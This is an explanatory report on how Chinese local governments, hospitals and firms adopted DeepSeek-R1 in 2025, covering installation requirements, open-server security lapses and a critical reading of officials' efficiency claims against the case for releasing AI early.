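# The rapid adoption of DeepSeek in Chinese government, hospitals and industry in 2025

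## DeepSeek-R1 and the case for releasing AI early

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. It designed the language model for problems that take many steps of reasoning, and let anyone download and use it for free. Within weeks, local governments, hospitals, carmakers and state-owned companies across China said they had adopted it. The speed of that adoption makes it a useful case for examining whether releasing AI early, and in steps, gives a society time to adjust.

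DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The first district government announced its adoption of the model on 8 February, and the first leading hospital did so on 10 February, three weeks after the release. National guidelines for government use of such models followed eight months later, on 10 October. Some medical papers date the release to 15 January, but this appears to be a mistake, because the release note (DeepSeek, 2025) and the licence file posted with the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, are both dated 20 January.

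### What DeepSeek released

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the general model underlying a system it had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, either mathematics with a known result or programming with a set of tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure strengthened whatever had led to the better ones. The company did not show the model how to reason. During this training, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students.

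R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore added examples of readable reasoning, further training on writing and general questions, and rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The resulting model, R1, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 37 billion of them at each step.

R1 first drew attention because it came close to the best American models. The obvious comparison was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The table gives some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

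| Test | What it measures | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

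These results come from DeepSeek's own tests of R1, and the o1 figures come from OpenAI's reports because the researchers found o1 difficult to access from mainland China. A Chinese hospital or city government would presumably have had the same difficulty. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, provided some outside evidence. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for style.

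Cost was the other reason for the attention. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output on its own service (a token is a word or part of one). A later version of the paper by Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure covers the reasoning training and the preparation of data for it, but leaves out the much larger job of training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it understates the full cost of building such a model from scratch.

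The licence allowed free commercial use, so organisations that ran the model themselves did not have to pay DeepSeek. Alongside the full model, DeepSeek released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek rated the two largest as equal to o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The distilled models are cheaper to run than the full R1 and usually weaker. An organisation that says it has "DeepSeek" may have any of the seven, so it is hard to judge from the name alone what the organisation can do with it.

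The release also mattered politically in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Chinese policy since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had focused on catching up with American companies, and regulators had softened their draft rules for generative AI in 2023 partly for that reason. R1 put Chinese models at the global frontier, which apparently surprised the country's leaders. They invited AI developers to high-level Communist Party meetings and encouraged local governments to speed up deployment. Local officials in early 2025 therefore had a capable free model and encouragement from national leaders to use it.

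### Open weights

A model's parameters are also called its weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of o1 on its own servers. Customers send in questions and receive answers, and the company can change the model, refuse a request or withdraw the service. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run a private copy, which DeepSeek cannot take back. Running a model on an organisation's own servers or private cloud is called local deployment. A hospital that does this need not send patients' records to an outside company.

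The download does not include the safety filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. According to Guo and colleagues, the filter compares each question with a list of sensitive keywords and passes any flagged conversation to a second model, which judges whether to retract the answer. In their tests, R1 averaged 95.0% across six public safety tests with the filter and 85.9% without it. On one of the six, HarmBench, the score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. The researchers trace R1's weakness on that test to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, so the drop probably overstates the physical danger. Still, an organisation that installs the model alone has the weaker protection unless it builds its own filter, which DeepSeek recommends but cannot enforce. Further training by a user can also weaken the protections in the weights.

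### Hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that sound plausible but are false, such as a court case that never happened or a drug dose that no guideline contains. This happens because a model generates a likely continuation of the text so far, a process that doesn't include looking up facts. R1 as released could not use a search engine, and its base model's knowledge stopped at July 2024. It would have had only older material for answering a question about a regulation from the autumn of 2024, unless someone supplied the text.

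The last row of the table gives some idea of how large the problem might be. R1 answered 30.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, against 47.0% for o1. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, R1 scored 63.7%, while V3, DeepSeek's earlier ordinary chat model, scored 68.0%. Extra reasoning did not help with recalling facts in Chinese, and may have hurt a little. The remaining questions include those a model declined to answer as well as those it got wrong, so the scores set only an upper limit on how often a model invents answers to questions of this kind. The questions are also deliberately obscure, and the models should do better on everyday ones.

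R1 became famous for mathematics and programming, where every answer could be checked during training. But much of the work in a government office or a clinic depends on particular facts, such as which rule applies or what a patient's earlier test showed, which is where R1 trailed o1 most clearly.

### Announcement, installation and routine use

Reports from early 2025 use "adopted", "connected" and "deployed" more or less interchangeably, but three stages need to be distinguished. Announcement means that an organisation has said it has adopted the model. Installation means that the model is running and that staff or the public can access it. Routine use means that people rely on it in their daily work. Each stage needs its own evidence. A press release is enough to establish an announcement, while establishing routine use requires something like usage logs, staff surveys or a count of the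 cases handled.

Most early figures count announcements. The best known appears in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. The article cites Zhiding, a Chinese think tank, which counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025. The count is good evidence of how quickly governments wanted to be seen using the model, but it doesn't measure how many officials used it in a given week. The article also describes the uses up to then as limited to customer and business services.

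Individual cases are also hard to assess. Beijing's city government said that it had begun using DeepSeek on 4 March, in an application that answers businesses' questions about registration and forms at any hour. If accurate, the statement shows that the city installed DeepSeek, but not how many businesses came to depend on the service. China Brief also reports that, three weeks after R1's release, Ningbo Zhoushan Port claimed to be using DeepSeek at its gates to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 handles only text, so other software presumably processed the images, and it is hard to tell from the claim what DeepSeek contributed.

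### The claim that early release gives society time

This episode can test the argument for early release that OpenAI made in its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI proposed releasing successively more powerful systems on the way to AGI and learning from each in the real world, a practice now called iterative deployment. "A gradual transition gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", the company wrote. It argued that this time would also let people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

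OpenAI reasoned that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so planning is unreliable without the experience that comes from using it. Mistakes with a weaker system do less harm than mistakes with a stronger one, so it is better to make them early, "while the stakes are relatively low", than to face a single transition that has to go right the first time. This argument depends on each step being small enough for people to absorb before the next arrives. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment was helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. At the time, it listed open-sourcing models among the ways of spreading their use, and expected wider use to do good.

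Later versions of the argument keep its core but shift the emphasis. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* appeared around the beginning of March 2025, about six weeks after R1. It treats AI progress as a continuous series of systems and says that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. One aim of iterative deployment, it says, is to "give society time to adapt to changes". It is more guarded about open weights, and says that anyone who shares the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious party might modify them. The post contrasts this approach with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model that the company initially held back. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025).

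In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". The 2023 essay made the slightly different claim that gradual release provides that time. Society could well need more time than a release leaves it. OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), supports continuing to build smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

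China in 2025 offers a fairly direct test of the 2023 version of the case for early release. R1 was well short of AGI, and officials and doctors could try it while the stakes were still modest, much as OpenAI had recommended. But DeepSeek had given the weights away and could not recall or alter the copies, so the organisations that installed the model and the authorities above them had to do most of the adapting. The dates show whether they understood the model and set rules for it before they relied on it or only afterwards.

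## How an organisation installs DeepSeek on its own computers

An organisation can get a small version of R1 running in an afternoon on a computer it already owns. The full model needs several servers with most of the specialised chips common in China. Neither version is much use to staff until someone connects it to the organisation's documents and the software they already use. Installation can take hours if the hardware is in place, but connecting the model to documents and software can take months.

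### The licence and the download

DeepSeek released R1's code and weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model and train other models on its outputs. The licence disclaims any warranty, so it gives a hospital no claim against DeepSeek if the hospital's copy produces a dangerous answer.

Licensing is a little more complicated for the distilled models, because DeepSeek made them by further training models that other companies had released. The model card of *DeepSeek-R1*, the description posted with the download, lists their origins. Four come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as MIT. The other two, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, come from Meta's Llama family, and Meta's licences add conditions such as a policy on acceptable use. An organisation that picks the 70-billion-parameter version therefore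 needs to check Meta's terms as well as DeepSeek's.

The download is simple but large. In *4✖8✖A800服务器部署满血版DeepSeek-R1-671B步骤*, the engineer jiangsanyin (2025) kept a log of installing the full model on four servers. The files came from ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, and took up 642 GB. Downloading them would take about an hour and a half at one gigabit per second, or about 15 hours at 100 megabits per second. The engineer recommends downloading the files once and copying them to the other three servers over the local network.

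On 7 March 2025 a threat-warning platform run by China's industry ministry reported that attackers were using search results and imitation websites to spread fake DeepSeek installers. The installers contained malware that could take control of a server, according to the March magazine of Qianxin (2025), a Beijing security company also known as Qi An Xin.

### Memory and chips

A model runs quickly only if its weights are in the chips' own memory, so an installer has to work out early on how much memory they take. This is the number of parameters times the number of bytes per parameter. DeepSeek released R1 in the FP8 format, which uses one byte per parameter, so its 671 billion parameters take about 671 GB. BF16, an older and more widely supported format, uses two bytes per parameter, which doubles the total to about 1,342 GB. Rounding each parameter to four bits (half a byte), a form of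 quantization, reduces the total to about 336 GB.

Using only a fraction of the parameters for each token saves R1 calculation but no memory, since the next token may need different ones.

The table shows the same calculation for all seven versions, based on their advertised sizes, along with two scores from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The memory figures cover only the weights.

| Version | GB at two bytes | GB at one byte | GB at four bits | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
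|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion (Qwen) | 14 | 7 | 3.5 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| 8 billion (Llama) | 16 | 8 | 4 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| 14 billion (Qwen) | 28 | 14 | 7 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| 32 billion (Qwen) | 64 | 32 | 16 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| 70 billion (Llama) | 140 | 70 | 35 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Full R1, 671 billion | 1,342 | 671 | 336 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The chips also need working memory for each conversation in progress, and the amount grows with the length of the text. R1's reasoning adds to that length. It averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024, but used fewer than 100 for a question like 1+1.

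Several Chinese installation guides assume Huawei's Atlas 800I A2, a server with eight 64 GB chips, or 512 GB in total. One such server cannot hold the full R1 at one byte per parameter. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, specifies at least two in its guide, which gives 1,024 GB and leaves about 350 GB for working memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would just fit into three servers, but CTyun specifies at least four. With other hardware, a single server can be enough. The guide to *DeepSeek-R1* for vLLM, a free program for running models, lists one newer Huawei server with 16 chips as an option. Dell lists the full model for single servers with Nvidia H200 or AMD MI300X chips, each of which has more than twice the memory of Huawei's 64 GB chip.

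The chips must also be able to calculate in the model's format. The first attempt by jiangsanyin failed because the four servers had Nvidia A800 chips, a cut-down version of the older A100, which do not support FP8. The engineer had to use BF16 weights instead, which doubled the memory needed and spread the model over 32 chips. The log marks only the last of four methods as a success. In CTyun's guide for Huawei chips, users also convert about 640 GB of FP8 weights into 1.3 TB of BF16, and need disk space for both copies. For an installation on two servers, they then round the weights back down to eight-bit integers. A guide on the model-sharing site Modelers (2025) links to weights that someone else has already converted, so users can skip the conversion but have to trust whoever did it.

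Smaller versions give lower-quality answers, and the table shows roughly how much lower. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest version is not far above that. The 32-billion version seems to offer the best balance of quality and memory. It beats the 70-billion one at mathematics and comes within about three points of it on science, while using less than half the memory. But the ranking could easily be different for summarising a patient's notes or explaining a housing rule. The two smallest versions were also built from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, which makes them an odd choice for a clinic or a public service desk.

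Quantization lowers quality further, usually slightly at eight bits and more at four. DeepSeek's published scores are for the models as it released them, so an organisation with a four-bit copy has to test that copy on its own work.

An organisation may need more chips to serve a whole office than to fit the model into memory. The 70-billion-parameter version needs at least three 64 GB chips at two bytes per parameter, or one at four bits. The hardware list for MindIE-LLM, Huawei's software for running models, gives eight chips for this version. It recommends two for the 8-billion version, although the weights would fill only a quarter of one chip's memory. The extra chips presumably provide working memory and speed, which matter when many people ask questions at the same time.

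### Starting the model

Serving software loads the weights, queues incoming questions and sends back the answers. Setting it up is a short step for the distilled models. DeepSeek's model card gives a one-line command that starts the 32-billion-parameter version with vLLM and splits it across two chips. For the full model, the card refers readers to the instructions for DeepSeek-V3. Modelers' guide for Huawei servers, dated 26 February, recommends a ready-made package containing the serving software and scripts, but also offers the option of installing each component by hand.

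Spreading the full model over several servers takes longer, because the machines have to exchange data constantly while they produce each answer. AI在线's *深度解析:通过 AIBrix 多节点部署 DeepSeek-R1 671B 模型* (2025) republishes a claim from a post by the developers of AIBrix, a tool for this job, that the tool cut the work from weeks to hours. The claim is advertising, but "weeks" gives at least a rough idea of how long the work took by hand.

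The installer also has to get some settings right. DeepSeek recommends keeping the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. It advises against using a system prompt, the standing instruction that chat software often places before a user's question. It also warns that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning and does worse unless the software makes it reason first. An office that used R1 with a chat program designed for another model could easily have got weaker answers than the published scores suggest, without knowing why.

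A local copy also lacks the safety filter on DeepSeek's own service. In the company's internal tests, which used 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's training, the unsafe share rose to 85.9% without the filter but was only 4.3% with it, mostly because the system refused 87.3% of the jailbreak questions. An organisation can probably do without such a filter on a tool for a few trusted staff, but leaving it out of a public website would be a serious omission.

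### Connecting documents and other software

At this point staff can chat with the model, but it has no information about their own organisation. Organisations usually solve this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a chosen document collection and gives them to the model to answer from.

Software first cuts the documents into short passages. A second, much smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. R1 then uses those passages to write its answer. When a new regulation comes out, for instance, the organisation can update the system by replacing a document, without changing R1's weights.

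R1 seems fairly well suited to this. It did poorly on SimpleQA, which tests answering from memory, but scored 82.5% on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from long documents. These results suggest that R1 is much better at answering from a text than from memory, but they don't measure how much retrieval adds, because the two tests contain different questions.

Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. The search can return the wrong passage or an expired version of a rule, and the model can misread the right one. The organisation also has to decide which staff may see which documents. Qianxin's February magazine (2025) gives the example of a company that connects its model to the personnel database without separating access rights, so an employee can ask what a colleague earns and get the exact figure.

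Linking the model to office or hospital software is harder still. A records system has to send R1 the right text, put the answer in the right place, enforce the user's permissions and keep a log. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 was weak at structured output, meaning text in a fixed format that another program can read, and that it could not use a search engine or a calculator. The surrounding software therefore had to do every search and calculation and check the format of every answer.

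How long installation takes depends mostly on what the organisation already has. Downloading the model and starting a distilled version on existing hardware each take hours. Buying servers can take months if a public body has to hold a tender. A computer can index a collection of documents in hours or days, but people have to gather them, remove the old ones and decide who may read what, which can take months. Linking the model to a hospital's record system can also take months. The first district government to adopt DeepSeek announced it 19 days after R1's release, which was ample time for the quick steps, on its existing machines or a cloud, but left very little for work that can take months.

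### All-in-one machines, clouds and DeepSeek's own service

An organisation without engineers can skip the early steps by buying an all-in-one machine (*yitiji* in Chinese). This is a server sold with a model and its software already installed, often including a chat page and a retrieval tool. The buyer connects it to the internal network, and the data can stay in the building. The seller typically handles repairs and updates under a support contract, but the buyer still has to supply the documents and manage the accounts.

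A buyer mainly needs to check which model the machine runs. A single Atlas 800I A2 with 512 GB of memory cannot hold the full R1 at eight bits per parameter, so it must run either a distilled model or the full one rounded to fewer bits. Chinese engineers call the full model *manxueban*, the "full-blooded" version. The term refers to the number of parameters but doesn't cover rounding, so a buyer would need to ask about both.

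An organisation can avoid buying chips by renting capacity from a cloud. A government cloud is a computing centre shared by the departments of a city or province, and telecom companies such as China Telecom sell similar capacity. The operator owns and maintains the chips and can install R1 once for many customers, so this is probably the fastest way for a whole city government to get the model. The data leave the department but stay with a contracted operator, often a state-owned one. The department depends on the operator to keep its data separate from other customers' and to tell it which version is running.

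DeepSeek's own paid interface takes the least work. The organisation's software sends each question over the internet, and DeepSeek runs and maintains the model. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* gives the launch prices as 16 yuan per million tokens of output and 4 yuan per million tokens of input, or 1 yuan for input that the service had recently processed. If each question involves 3,000 tokens of retrieved text and 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, it costs about 0.028 yuan. An office of 1,000 people who each ask 20 questions a day on 250 working days would ask 5 million questions a year, at a cost of about 140,000 yuan, or roughly $19,000. Two eight-chip servers would almost certainly cost many times that, before electricity and staff. A local installation makes sense on price only if the organisation uses the model very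 heavily or already owns the hardware.

Control over data was a better reason, and organisations had some grounds to worry about DeepSeek's service in early 2025. In its February magazine, Qianxin describes a month of attacks on the service, which led DeepSeek to temporarily restrict new registrations to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers on 28 January. Two days later Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to outsiders, with more than a million records that included users' prompts. DeepSeek quickly took it offline. Secrecy rules also prohibit putting some government material on any outside service.

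### Servers left open to the internet

Local deployment protects data only if outsiders cannot reach the server, and many of the people who installed models in early 2025 seem not to have checked this. Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program that became popular because it easily downloads and starts a model on an ordinary computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it is running on. It also does not require a password by default, which is reasonable while one person uses one machine. But once someone changes the settings so that colleagues can connect, everybody who can reach the machine can use it, including anyone on the public internet if the machine is exposed to it.

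China's national vulnerability database published an entry on the problem on 1 March 2025. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025) rates it as high severity and warns that outsiders could steal models, feed in false information, use up computing power, stop the service or change the system's configuration. The entry offered no detailed fix at the time. Qianxin reported that three other official bodies had also issued notices by late March. Organisations can take the ordinary precautions of keeping the server off the public internet and requiring a login without waiting for a new version of Ollama.

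The best-known figure for the scale of the problem comes from Qianxin's February magazine. The company's internet-mapping platform, which looks for machines that respond on the public internet, found 8,971 Ollama servers. Of these, 6,449 were active, and 88.9% of the active ones, or about 5,700, were open to anyone without a login. According to the magazine, attackers had already used automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and take over their computing power, and some of the servers crashed.

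In the foreword to the same issue, the editor claims that 88.9% of privately deployed models were open to the internet, which goes well beyond the count. A scan of this kind cannot detect a hospital's server on a closed internal network, so the total leaves out careful installations. Ollama also runs many models besides DeepSeek's, and hobbyists use it as well as institutions. Qianxin sells protection against this danger, and the article ends by recommending security assessments and access controls. The figure is good evidence that thousands of servers were open, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of government or hospital installations were.

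A much larger scan, published in 2026, found the same weakness around the world. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet, found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Far fewer were online at any one time. Of the total, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Beijing had 30% of the hosts in China, and Shanghai and Guangdong together had another 21%. Worldwide, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband, so many of them probably belonged to individuals.

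The machines mostly ran small, compressed models, as expected from the memory calculations. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations that SentinelLABS observed, and the most common size was between 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen2 were the most common model families. The distilled R1 models have the same basic designs as Llama and Qwen, so the scan may have counted them in those families, which makes it hard to tell how many hosts were running DeepSeek.

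The risk from an open server depends on what its owner has connected to it. If the server runs only a model, the owner mainly loses electricity and computing time, although criminals can also use the model to write spam or phishing messages. A retrieval system makes the risk more serious, because a stranger may be able to get internal documents by asking the model about them. SentinelLABS saw configurations that suggested such systems, and about 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call other software. The servers are difficult to shut down because no single company runs them, and the researchers could not identify the type of network for between 16% and 19% of the hosts.

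## Adoption by local governments

Between early February and early March 2025, dozens of Chinese local governments announced that they had installed DeepSeek. The best-documented cases are in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong. Some districts there already ran other AI models, so adding DeepSeek's R1 model was a smaller step for them than their announcements suggested.

### From Longgang to Beijing

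Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, installed the full R1 in the early hours of 8 February and opened it to staff the same day, according to *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025), a report in the newspaper 现代快报. The model ran on the government extranet, which links public offices without putting their data on the open internet. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reported that the model supported more than 20,000 civil servants, but gave no figure for how many used it.

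Longgang had already launched 34 government AI applications on other Chinese models since 2024, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). The district presumably had the servers, staff accounts and much of the supporting software in place, which helps to explain how it adopted DeepSeek so quickly.

Shenzhen's city government put R1 on its own cloud on 10 February. It held a citywide training session on 13 February, according to Pandaily's *Chinese City Shenzhen Introduced “AI Civil Servants”*, and opened the service to every agency on 16 February. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) reported that the city had tested the system's functions, security and behaviour under heavy load. Such tests mostly show whether a service will keep running, and the announcement gave no figure for how often the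 answers were right.

On 22 February Shenzhen added a DeepSeek assistant for residents, Shen Xiao i, to its public services app. The assistant draws on more than 90,000 policy documents, 680,000 questions and answers, and nearly 10,000 guides to official procedures. These figures come from 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing that the secretariat of Hong Kong's legislature prepared for members about to visit the city.

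Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, announced on 16 February that it had installed R1 and V3 on its extranet, using Chinese-made hardware. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reported that at least eight cities had made similar announcements by the next day. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had also installed R1. Its data bureau planned to begin with the complaints hotline and add other departments later.

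Futian, another Shenzhen district, attracted the most attention when it announced 70 "AI civil servants" on 15 February. (Xinhua dates their launch to 18 February.) Li Xiaoming, the official who coordinates the system, explained in 现代快报 that each one is an account. Thirty-five offices shared the accounts, typically with one or two per department, and could use them for 240 kinds of task. Li said the question he heard most often was how to operate them. He took this as a sign that staff were trying the system out, though it also suggests that many had barely started.

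Liaoning, a province in the north-east, connected DeepSeek to its 12345 hotline, the number people across China call with complaints and non-emergency questions. On 19 February, *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (Global Times, 2025) reported that the province expected to organise data 20 times as efficiently as by hand. Two weeks later, *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) reported the 20-fold gain as already achieved, attributing the figure to the local government. Neither article describes any measurement of the gain.

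Beijing's assistant for businesses, also called "AI civil servant", followed on 4 March. The city government (北京市人民政府) has since drafted a more ambitious plan for public comment, *北京市全面深化“一网通办”推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划（2026—2027年）*. It proposes AI agents that guide applicants through procedures in particular fields, and AI tools that help officials check submitted documents.

### What "fully deployed" covered

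Zhiding counted 72 governments as "fully deployed" by early March. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and a little over 330 at the level below, most of them cities. If Zhiding counted only these two levels, about one government in five had adopted the model within seven weeks of its release.

China Brief does not give Zhiding's criteria, and the installations of that period differed greatly. The data bureau in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, put R1 on its extranet, where users of one existing platform could chat with it, filter queries and correct errors in documents, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025). Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, went further on 26 February by adding a drafting assistant to the office software that all its government staff use, according to China Daily's *Integration of DeepSeek into office system boosts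 efficiency in Haizhu* (2025). Suzhou, near Shanghai, installed R1 and V3 on a public computing platform that provides cloud services and storage. This gave the platform's customers access to the models but did not in itself mean that the models were used to run the city.

Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, had some of the most ambitious plans. It began with a chatbot, the 12345 hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services. At a press conference in March, a city official claimed that DeepSeek could help save lives because the dispatch system can recommend first aid. A mistake in the dispatch system could do far more harm than a badly formatted memo in Ordos, but the two uses count equally in a tally of deployments.

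"Fully" may also refer to the model's size. Officials in Shenzhen and Zhengzhou stressed that they had installed the "full-blooded", or full-size, R1. A city could install the full-size model and still offer its staff only a chat page.

Wang Lei, chairman of the Beijing software company Wenge, told Ma that installing the model was only a first step. He believes the real gains come from adding software that fits the model to local policies, then testing it extensively. Wenge sells such software. It built Guanxin, an assistant that helps staff at Beijing's Zhongguancun technology zone with community inspections, drafting and meeting minutes.

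Some governments were still looking for uses for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has published a document from the city of Xiamen that lists more than 100 possible applications, a few of which specifically recommend DeepSeek. Each entry includes contact details, presumably so that companies can offer to build the application. Most are innocuous, such as finding omissions in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but several, mainly from district governments, concern surveillance.

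### A case from upload to decision

In one case, an official at Futian's labour arbitration office used the system to prepare an arbitration award. A man surnamed Hu had broken his leg in an accident at work and applied for arbitration over his injury benefits. The official uploaded the hearing record, the assessment of Hu's capacity to work and the decision recognising his injury as work-related. The software looked up the relevant rules and set out the main elements of the case, including the amount of compensation. The official checked and adjusted these, formatted the text as required and generated the award with one click.

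According to 现代快报, the whole process took no more than four minutes, down from half a day. In Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*, Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's data bureau, said it took one second, but he was presumably describing only the final click.

Four minutes is enough time for a computer to write a draft, but very little for a person to reread the record of a hearing and recalculate the compensation. Unless the official knew the case well enough to spot mistakes quickly, a check that fits into four minutes cannot have been thorough. The compensation figure needs particular care because R1 could not use a calculator. The figure is more likely to be correct if separate software did the arithmetic, but 现代快报 does not explain which part of the system did it.

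Futian used the same approach for administrative penalties. Officials uploaded records of their case discussions, and the system drafted the penalty decision within seconds. In both examples the finished document can cost somebody money, so careful human review matters more than fast drafting.

The district issued rules for this check in September 2024, before R1 existed and more than a year before the national guidelines. According to Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處), the rules let an AI system assist but not make decisions, and its output takes effect only after a designated "human guardian" confirms it. Gao said that the guardian is accountable if something goes wrong. This establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but it does less to ensure that anyone notices one. A guardian who is busy, or who has seen the system get 50 routine cases right, may well confirm the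 next one without reading it closely.

Residents had already raised some of these problems when Futian consulted them on draft rules for "robot employees". One asked the district to prevent leaks of personal information, another worried about a system going out of control, and a third asked whether service would get worse. The district's human resources bureau (福田区人力资源局) replied that departments would regularly assess each system's service and decide from the results whether to keep it. Those assessments would be better evidence than the February announcement, which gave only headline figures.

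In Shenzhen, AI software shows hotline operators relevant information during a call, drafts a title and summary of the complaint, and suggests which department should handle it. The Hong Kong briefing attributes the drafting to a large model without naming DeepSeek. When a complaint involves several departments, one has to take the lead. Zhang Shijia, who heads the technical department of Liaoning's hotline, told Ma that staff used to choose the right one about 85% of the time, and that DeepSeek raised the figure to over 95% by analysing earlier cases. This seems a sensible use of a fallible model, since a department that receives the wrong complaint can send it back.

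### The figures that governments published

Futian reported that its system corrected document formatting with over 95% accuracy and cut review time by 90%. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025) repeats these and several other figures from the district's own statement. Other governments soon published their own figures, and the table lists the main ones.

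| Government | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futian | Accuracy of format corrections | Not given | Over 95% |
| Futian | Time spent reviewing documents | Not given | 90% less |
| Futian | Public requests sent to the right department | 70% | 95% |
| Liaoning | Lead department identified correctly | About 85% | Over 95% |
| Guangzhou | Hotline calls directed correctly | Not given | 97% |
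| Guangzhou | Average wait for callers | Not given | 43% less |
| Meizhou | Average wait for callers | 32 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Meizhou | Time to resolve a call | 254 seconds | 194 seconds |

Every figure comes from the government that adopted the system, and none has a published method. Futian did not report how many documents it tested, who judged them or what counted as an error. Format accuracy is also a limited measure because it covers matters such as layout, and a perfectly formatted document can still cite the wrong regulation.

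Another reason to doubt the numbers is that Futian published them on 15 February, five days after the city installed R1 on its cloud. One was a 25% improvement in how often departments finished tasks on time, which would be hard to establish in five days. Since July 2023 the district had run an earlier government model based on Huawei's Pangu, which it upgraded by connecting DeepSeek. Some of the gains may therefore come from the older system or from a short trial.

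Meizhou, a smaller city in Guangdong, officially connected DeepSeek to its hotline on Friday 21 February and published shorter waiting times the next day, according to Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025). Unless the city had run an unannounced trial, the figures for waiting times with DeepSeek cover about a day of calls. Waiting times vary with the number of callers, so a quiet Friday could have produced much of the difference.

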